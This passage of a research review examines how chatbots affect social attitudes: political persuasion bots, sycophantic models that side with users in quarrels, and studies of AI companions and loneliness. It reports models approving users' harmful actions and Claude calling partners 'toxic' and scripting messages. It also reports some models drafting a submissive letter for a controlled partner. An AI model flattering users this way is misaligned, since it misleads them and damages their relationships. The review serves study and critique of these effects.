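Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that played a political ally and agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower with the ally that disagreed and 0.28 points lower with the opponent that agreed. An AI companion that tends to be sycophantic resembles the ally that agreed, even if it never mentions a political party. A company that adjusts its companion to please users would therefore have little reason to make it more like the other chatbots.

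### Arguing while listening

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel tested whether a chatbot's manner makes a difference. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, was labeled "AI" and didn't claim to belong to a party. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total, participants gave their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine. The chatbot then argued against each participant's most extreme view.

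One version of the chatbot stated its counterarguments firmly and directly. Another made similar objections but acknowledged the participant's points, used cautious language and asked questions. Psychologists call these techniques conversational receptiveness and active listening. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

Both versions made people's views less extreme than the firefighter chat did (d of about 0.27), and the two versions did not differ significantly in this effect. On the feeling thermometer, people who had talked to the listening version were warmer toward those who disagreed with them on the issue than people who had talked to the blunt version (d = 0.55) or about firefighters (d = 0.23).

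Going by these two figures, more than half of the 0.55 seems to have come from the blunt chatbot making people colder. But the blunt version didn't seem to worsen people's views on a second measure, which asked whether people who disagree are selfish, intelligent, open-minded and so on. On that measure, the listening version did better than both of the others by the same amount (d = 0.31). So the evidence that listening helps is stronger than the evidence that bluntness does harm.

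People who had talked to the listening version were also more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them than those who had talked to the blunt one (d = 0.29). During the chat, they copied some of the chatbot's courteous language. But in the second experiment, they were no more receptive than other participants when replying to another person's opinion on a different topic, so the courtesy may not carry over to other conversations. Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the chat, so there is no evidence that the warmer feelings lasted.

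This chatbot is closer to an AI companion than one that plays a Republican is, because companions usually speak as themselves. The way a companion disagrees with a user about politics might affect how the user feels about people who hold the opposing view.

### Human pairs on video calls

Santoro and Broockman (2022) studied real Democrats and Republicans in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*. They paired strangers from opposite parties for a video call of about ten minutes and asked them to describe their perfect day. They told some pairs that their partner supported the other party and told the rest nothing.

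Both groups therefore had the same kind of conversation with the same kind of person, but the people who knew they were talking to an opponent ended up 9 points warmer toward the other party's voters (d = 0.34). Three months later, the effect had vanished (d = −0.02). In the experiment that CIVICA describes, however, talking to someone from the other side reduced affective polarization, and this effect was still present after three months.

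In a second experiment with 338 people, Santoro and Broockman again found that talking about a perfect day increased warmth (d = 0.41). Other pairs discussed either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the other party. Neither topic significantly affected warmth. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to than the comparison group (d = −0.67).

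The conversations about what people disliked had some encouraging results. They lasted longest, with a median of about 18 minutes compared with 13 or 14 for the others, and participants were more likely to say afterward that it is important for the two sides to talk. In many of the recordings, people agreed with their partner's criticisms of their own party. The estimated effect on warmth was positive (d = 0.15), but an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

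Lira Luttges and colleagues see a contrast with their own results. They argue that political disagreement between human partisans doesn't make them warmer toward each other, but that disagreement with an AI can, perhaps because users don't have to worry about being judged.

The comparison isn't fair, though. Santoro and Broockman asked people to discuss the parties themselves, while the chatbots discussed the environment or immigration. Santoro and Broockman avoided single issues because opponents often turn out to agree on them, and the chats about the environment may have revealed such agreement. The human partners also each had a side to defend, whereas the people who talked to chatbots were told to find out what the other side thought. A better test would have participants interview a human and a chatbot about the same issue in the same way.

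### Information or warmth

In research on human contact, lower anxiety and greater empathy seem to matter more than knowledge. Lira Luttges and colleagues think synthetic contact instead works mainly by giving people information that contradicts their stereotypes.

The researchers' best evidence comes from the experiment with the *Space Invaders* group. When another AI model rated the conversations, the cats-and-dogs chatbot scored slightly higher on empathy than the Republican one and about the same on friendliness. But only the Republican chatbot made Democrats warmer toward Republicans, so a chatbot's friendliness isn't enough by itself to have this effect.

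People learn something about Republicans from a friendly chat with one, especially if they are Democrats who expect Republicans to be hostile, but not from a friendly chat about cats. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning what Republicans believe from the effect of having a pleasant conversation with something that represents them.

The researchers also had the AI model rate how much each chatbot contradicted stereotypes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chatbots that represented the other party scored 2.83 on average and the cats-and-dogs chatbot scored 1.33. This was the largest difference they found between the two kinds of conversation, but the scoring rules made a large difference likely. They gave a 1 to any chatbot that didn't represent a social group, so the cats-and-dogs chatbot had almost no chance of scoring well. And 2.83 is slightly below 3, the score for an even mixture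 of content that fits the stereotype and content that contradicts it. (In a separate analysis of the study on beliefs, messages that actively confirmed a stereotype were rare.)

That study offers some support for the information account. Democrats whose guesses about Republicans improved more also tended to become warmer toward them (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans showed no such link (−0.01), but they still became about 3.5 points warmer toward Democrats. If this change was real, something other than corrected beliefs about the environment must have caused it.

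The explanations are even harder to separate in the later experiments, on choosing a real conversation and on warmth after a week. For these, the researchers rewrote the chatbot's instructions to make it warm and funny, emphasize shared values, and admit where its own side gets things wrong. The new version was friendlier and more empathic than the cats-and-dogs chatbot, and also more informative about the other party.

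Hruschka and Appel provide the most direct evidence that a chatbot's warmth matters, because they varied how the chatbot argued. Both versions gave counterarguments, but only the one that listened improved people's feelings toward opponents. That chatbot's arguments may also have differed in substance, since a chatbot that concedes points will present a more moderate case.

One explanation for most of these results is that a pleasant conversation may improve feelings about a group only if people connect it with that group. Santoro and Broockman's comparison pairs discussed the same enjoyable topic but didn't know they were talking to opponents, and the people who discussed cats and dogs weren't talking to a Republican. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot had no party, but it disagreed with participants, and the researchers then asked participants how they felt about people who disagree with them.

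This doesn't necessarily conflict with Santoro and Broockman, who found no evidence that warmth toward the partner explained their results. Both groups in their study talked about their perfect day, so there was no obvious reason for one group to like their partners more. The groups differed in whether they knew that the person they liked was an opponent.

On this explanation, information and warmth overlap, because one thing people learn is that an opponent can be pleasant to talk to. Researchers could test this with four Republican chatbots, each combining a friendly or curt manner with surprising or predictable opinions. If manner mattered most, a curt chatbot could make people dislike a group even while describing its views accurately.

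## Chatbots that took the user's side in personal quarrels

The chatbots in the political experiments had instructions to speak for a party or argue a case. An ordinary AI assistant may take the user's side in a quarrel with a friend or relative without any such instructions.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models side with users, then tested how this affects people in a conflict.

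### How often models approve

Earlier studies of sycophancy mostly checked whether models agree with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues looked at whether models approve of what the user did. A model can approve of the user's actions while disagreeing with what the user says, as when a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the model replies, "You did what's right for you."

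The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three sets of texts. The first had 3,027 requests for advice, and the second had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The third had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the vote had gone against the writer.

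An AI model then checked whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. The endorsement rate is the share of approvals among the replies that did one or the other. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

In response to the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the paper charts each model's difference from the human rate. If it meant 1.48 times the human rate, the models would have approved only 58% of the time.

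The human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers chose posts where the writer lost the vote. The rates also exclude replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, the rate on requests for advice is based on 885 replies out of a possible 3,027, so a model that usually avoided taking sides could still have a high rate.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish cause and effect but questioned their method. Meng's main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too.

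In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argued that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Many users see it as a neutral outsider, so the researchers compared it with people who had no stake in the dispute. Their results also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers. They agreed that nobody knows how close friends would compare.

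A friend may well be as biased as a chatbot, but most people know this about their friends. Meng's objection to the baseline also concerns only how models' sycophancy compares with people's, so it doesn't affect the experiments on what sycophancy does to users.

### What approval did to people in a conflict

In two preregistered experiments, 1,605 people in the US imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. Reddit voters had decided the writer was wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior.

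In a third preregistered experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

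| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The real conflicts are the most informative because participants knew the other person and presumably already had an opinion about who was at fault. Even so, after one conversation, people who had talked to the approving chatbot scored 25% higher on feeling they were right and 10% lower on willingness to make amends than the other group.

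In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

A warm, friendly tone made no significant difference to people's judgments. People trusted a reply less when told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but this made no significant difference to their judgments either, so labeling advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't protect users. The replies influenced people more if they thought the adviser was more objective. Participants often described the approving models as "fair" or "honest."

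Cheng and colleagues took these measurements right after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later made up with the other person. Their main outcomes also left out how warmly participants felt toward that person, and people can refuse to apologize without liking the other person any less.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took these as approval.

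Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, using an AI model to remove any affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In their experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

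This suggests that criticism may account for some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things. After a sympathetic chat, the daughter who argued with her mother might think no worse of her but still feel more justified in not calling.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no sessions. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent about as much time with other people. The topics included careers and personal habits, so this result isn't specifically about quarrels.

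### Why users prefer it

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the approving chatbot's replies higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Users therefore prefer the version that makes them less willing to reconcile. A company that trains its models on user ratings, or judges them by how many people return, could select that version without intending to harm users' relationships.

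Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People seem to like agreement only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read replies to written conflict scenarios. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell for flattering ones. Warmth ratings mostly followed a similar pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts they rose again for the most gushing replies.

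People probably notice flattery more easily in conflicts that aren't their own. Still, if obvious flattery puts users off, companies have more reason to build models that agree in a measured tone, and users may find their bias harder to recognize.

### "Toxic" partners and ready-made messages

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analyzed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models classified and summarized the conversations so no researcher saw what a particular person had written.

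The study was about "disempowerment," which here means that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Anthropic gives these rates for conversations with severe potential to do so:

- **Reality distortion (1 in 1,300).** The model confirms unfounded beliefs, such as a user's theory about what somebody secretly thinks.
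- **Value judgment distortion (1 in 2,100).** The user relies on the model to decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Action distortion (1 in 6,000).** The user hands over personal decisions, for example by having the model write a breakup message and sending it unchanged.

Severe cases were rare, but problems were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where quarrels come up. About 8% of these conversations had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Moderate or severe reality distortion most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, and its most common cause was sycophantic agreement.

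In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic," "manipulative" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. The users kept asking questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me," and some ended relationships based on the answers. In another group, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some users sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and came back regretting it, including one quoted in a summary as saying "It wasn't me."

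Users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits the experiments. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got below-average ratings.

Transcripts can't show whether someone's feelings changed permanently. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they didn't know how a user had felt about a partner beforehand or would feel a month later. They found signs of users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of users acting against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a breakup may never tell the chatbot. But the study had no comparison group, and a person who sends 100 messages complaining about a partner might have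 left anyway.

The AI model that classified the conversations also had only the user's account. It could detect that Claude had called a partner manipulative, but not whether the partner really was, so some of Claude's verdicts may have been correct. Over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the ratings could still be quite inaccurate.

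### Less sycophantic models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. One common pattern was Claude agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

Claude took users' side partly because they pushed back on its answers. They did so in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

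Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations with this kind of pressure and used them in training Claude Opus 4.7. To test the new model, the company had it continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. The new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things had changed too.

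Yu and Rau compared the sycophancy of ten models from several companies, using 20 real conflicts and AI graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most. The models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work, so they seem most biased when users' closest relationships are at stake.

Both tests measured the models' replies, not how those replies affected users. A less sycophantic model would probably leave people more willing to make up, but nobody has yet shown this with the newer models.

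### When the user is right

Sometimes the user deserves support. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts that participants discussed in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Willingness to make amends is not a sensible goal in every quarrel, though it is in the Reddit disputes, where voters had found the writer at fault.

Abuse is the clearest exception. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models with a scripted request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She refused at first, but now blames herself and wants help writing an apology that promises to do what he says. The study varied the language (nine in all), the boyfriend's excuse and how upset he was.

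A reply counted as protective if it declined to write the letter, called the boyfriend's behavior controlling, told the woman she was not to blame, and treated the decision as hers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Some replies contradicted themselves. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the boyfriend's kind of argument as manipulation, then drafted a letter in which the woman agreed to share her location.

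A model trained simply to encourage apologies would fail this woman, but so would a sycophantic one, because it would agree with her belief that she is at fault. A model would have to disagree with her to take her side. Her case is a good reason for models to support people whose partners mistreat them, but it doesn't justify sycophancy.

The boyfriend could also be the one using the chatbot. He might truthfully say that his last girlfriend cheated on him, that he can't sleep, and that his current girlfriend won't do one small thing to reassure him. A chatbot that sides with its user would then support the controlling partner. Chang and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, since models refused no more often when the boyfriend's excuse was a past betrayal than when he only claimed to love his girlfriend.

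### Hearing one side

Chang and colleagues knew who was in the wrong because they wrote the story. A chatbot normally has only one person's account, and even an honest account leaves things out. How a user tells the story can also affect the reply. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that models often supported the user when stories about teachers or bosses were in the first person, but more often gave a detached interpretation or reversed the judgment when the stories were in the third person. The dataset was small, and a detached reply isn't necessarily fairer, because changing "I" to "she" adds no facts.

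Even a reply that admits uncertainty can push the user toward one interpretation, as *What Did They Mean?* points out. For example, a companion might tell the daughter that it can't know what her mother meant, then advise her on how to deal with a mother who meant to hurt her.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASIDE*, interviewed 14 people who had recently used AI after arguing with their partner by text. One woman's partner had given his AI only his own account, and she said the AI had "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict." She warned that when partners consult AI separately, the result is "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other."

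One remedy would be for the chatbot to help users ask the other person for their point of view, which would be more useful than asking users to imagine it. Zhang and colleagues cite a series of 25 experiments in which imagining another person's point of view didn't make people's judgments more accurate, while asking that person directly did. If a companion asks the daughter what her mother was worried about, she may come up with a confident but wrong answer.

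Zhang and colleagues' tool, ASIDE, uses both partners' accounts. It replays a couple's text argument as a pixel-art scene, with thought bubbles showing an AI's guesses about what each person was feeling. Each partner corrects the bubbles alone, then they watch the result together and see where they misread each other. Ten couples tried it and said it helped them look at their argument from the outside. The study had no comparison group, and couples who volunteer for this are probably on fairly good terms. ASIDE could be dangerous for the woman with the controlling boyfriend, who might not feel free to write what she thinks.

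A chatbot usually has only one person's account of a quarrel. It can acknowledge that the user is hurt without deciding who is to blame. It can also separate what the other person did from what the user thinks it meant. For example, if a user says "she doesn't care about me" after their mother hung up on them, the user is guessing at the mother's feelings, and only she can confirm the guess.

The same distinction helps with abuse. If the woman's account is true, her boyfriend's demand is controlling whatever his motives, and a chatbot can say so without diagnosing him as a narcissist. It should also ask whether users are afraid of the other person before encouraging them to get back in touch. If the daughter isn't afraid of her mother, the companion has no good reason to tell her that her mother isn't worth calling.

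## Companions and users' ties to family and friends

If the woman who argued with her mother keeps talking to her AI companion every evening for a year, she might call her mother less often because the companion takes up her evenings, but still be as fond of her as ever. Or she might keep calling every Sunday but find the calls more and more disappointing. Researchers call the first outcome social displacement, in which time spent with a technology replaces time spent with people. The second is a change in her social attitude toward her mother.

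Researchers can count calls and shared meals to see whether companions displace time with family and friends, but they have to ask users how they feel about those people to learn about attitudes. Many studies of companions have instead measured loneliness, which is different from both. Someone can be lonely because they see few people or because the people they see don't seem to understand them, and they can become less lonely without changing their opinion of anyone.

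### Lawsuits by families

The most serious accusations come from families' lawsuits and are unproven. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brings cases against technology companies, announced in October that it had filed three new lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging negligence resulting in the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. CBS News (2026) reported on a separate suit in which a mother alleges that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters, has also faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

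Alleging that a chatbot contributed to a death is different from alleging that it urged someone to keep away from their family. Transcripts could show whether a chatbot gave such advice. It would be much harder to prove that the advice changed how the user felt about their family, because a teenager may have withdrawn from their parents before confiding in a chatbot. Lawsuits also can't show how common the problem is, because people don't sue when a chatbot encourages them to contact their family.

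### Companion users over a year

Surveys of ordinary users give a better idea of what is typical. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner."

In a survey of chatbot users, those who used the chatbot mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it this way. Stanford HAI announced the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). But the researchers surveyed people only once,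 which can't show that anything got worse.

Loneliness can lead people to use companions, so a survey that finds users lonelier than nonusers doesn't show that companions made them lonely. Suppose a daughter stopped visiting her mother in January, felt lonely, and started using a companion in March. A survey in June would find a lonely user who rarely sees her family, but her loneliness led her to the companion (reverse causation). If many people start using companions for similar reasons, users will be lonelier than nonusers from the first day (self-selection). The survey would then produce the same result even if companions had no effect or helped a little.

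Following the same people over time can help with this problem. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users. About a year later, 439 of them responded to a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

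Both links were weak. The first had a standardized coefficient of −0.17, meaning that someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average tended to spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. The second was about 0.15. Multiplying the two coefficients links that much extra chatbot use to a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether people had cut back on seeing others before or after becoming heavy users, because only the second survey asked about time with other people, alongside current chatbot use. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. The most intensive users were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction cannot fully replace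 the missing answers.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The repeated surveys gave them a better chance of finding out whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship came first.

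Folk and Dunn's results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. So there is some evidence that people turn to chatbots because they feel disconnected, and some that companions make loneliness worse. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. Neither measure captures how someone feels about a particular friend or relative.

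### Two weeks without AI

People who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, and a randomized experiment avoids this problem. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They studied existing users because it is hard to find people who have never tried a chatbot. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

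Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether an ordinary assistant affects people's social lives.

The table shows how much more each measure changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

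| Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Number of interactions, from daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |

The evidence that AI use displaces contact with other people is fairly good. People who gave up AI for two weeks had more contact with others. The average increase in time spent socializing was not statistically significant, but the difference grew significantly over the two weeks. Working time did not change significantly.

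When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. These exchanges are small, but needing a recipe also gives someone a reason to call a parent. 42% noticed little or no change.

The experiment provides much less evidence about attitudes. The closest measure is satisfaction with social interactions, which rose by an amount just short of statistical significance. Even a clear increase could mean that people saw their favorite friends more often, not that they thought better of anyone. About 8.5% said they had been more present or genuine in conversations, which suggests that more than the amount of contact changed for a few of them.

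Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was −0.16. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because the earlier figure was an average over the experiment's two weeks, while the later one came from a single survey that only 442 people answered and was analyzed differently. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, which could explain why the difference lasted. However, among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

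Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and people who make such a sacrifice may look for signs that it was worthwhile. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before finishing the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to receive a bonus of $80 rather than $5.71. The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts.

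Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People most attached to a companion would probably have refused, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

### A month of personal conversations

In a French experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* describes the experiment, which had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

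The people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found their conversations with AI pleasant. Together with the American experiment, this is decent evidence that using AI can reduce contact with other people.

The effects may be quite small, however. The study's plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), called for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Participants were told to talk every day about their feelings, goals and concerns, and a month of this could make some people brood whether they were talking to a chatbot or writing in a diary. The researchers had anticipated that the conversations might encourage rumination,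 but their control group did nothing comparable. A group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily reflection.

Unlike most studies in this area, the French experiment also included direct questions about close relationships. The researchers planned to ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, their satisfaction with their partner, with their close family and friends, and with their friendships in general. They report adverse effects "across outcome categories." Their plan combined these questions in one category with whether people had someone to rely on. If they kept to those categories, people's relationships seem to have suffered in some way, but this doesn't establish that anyone felt colder toward a partner or parent.

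The plan also describes how a change in attitude could lead to less contact. When users discuss a conflict, the AI may take their side and reinforce their grievances, making them less keen to see the other person. Experiments on sycophantic advice give some support to the first step. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that he imagined this happening in some cases. It remains a guess, because the researchers never saw the conversations. But if he is right, a dinner eaten alone isn't always a sign of simple displacement, since the daughter might have had time to visit her mother but no longer wanted to.

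### When companions help or make no difference

Other experiments have had better results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The conversations lasted 15 minutes, and in one version people had them daily for a week, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the French results, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening even if a month of such evenings leaves them with fewer people to have dinner with.

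UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which students texted another student, texted a chatbot or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and they were also the most likely to continue afterward.

Some people have few others to talk to, so a chatbot can't displace many of their conversations. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. However, in the first Character.AI survey, using a chatbot for companionship did not seem to make up for the lower well-being of people with few close ties.

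Some users believe companions improve their relationships with people. In a study by Guingrich and Graziano, regular users of Replika, an app sold as an AI friend, said it had been good for their social lives. Their view deserves some weight because they know their own relationships best. A shy person might well practice a difficult conversation with Replika and then have it with a sister. But people who felt the app had harmed their relationships may have stopped using it, and a survey of current users would then miss them. Users who are fond of a companion also have a reason to think well of its influence.

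The same researchers later ran a randomized trial with 183 people, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). Participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

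That is mildly reassuring, but a trial with about 90 people in each group is likely to detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The differences in the deactivation experiment were less than half that size. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect on their interactions with other people. But people who already wanted to connect with others were more likely to see it as humanlike, so differences between users, rather than the chatbot, may explain this pattern.

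In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial to test whether a companion's manner makes a difference. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

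People who used the warmer versions became more attached to the AI. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and had a stronger wish for future AI companionship. But the researchers found no significant difference in a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any effect was probably small. Whether the AI could remember earlier conversations also made no difference to this measure.

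People can grow more attached to an AI without becoming noticeably less connected to others, at least over a month. But the trial randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI and had no group without one. If ten minutes a day with any chatbot displaces a little human contact, this would happen in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

### What people come to expect from each other

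The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is still the clearest evidence of a change in attitude without displacement. The sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but not the time they spent with others. The drop may come from comparing people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average, while the gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic group didn't feel significantly less understood by people than the neutral group did, but they felt almost as understood by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that the narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That figure is correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign people to feel a narrower gap.

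Users of the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, even though the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. The study lasted only three weeks, and the researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. A companion that mostly talks about its user's favorite films might have less influence.

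In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name someone they would normally turn to for advice about it. After discussing the situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, participants predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

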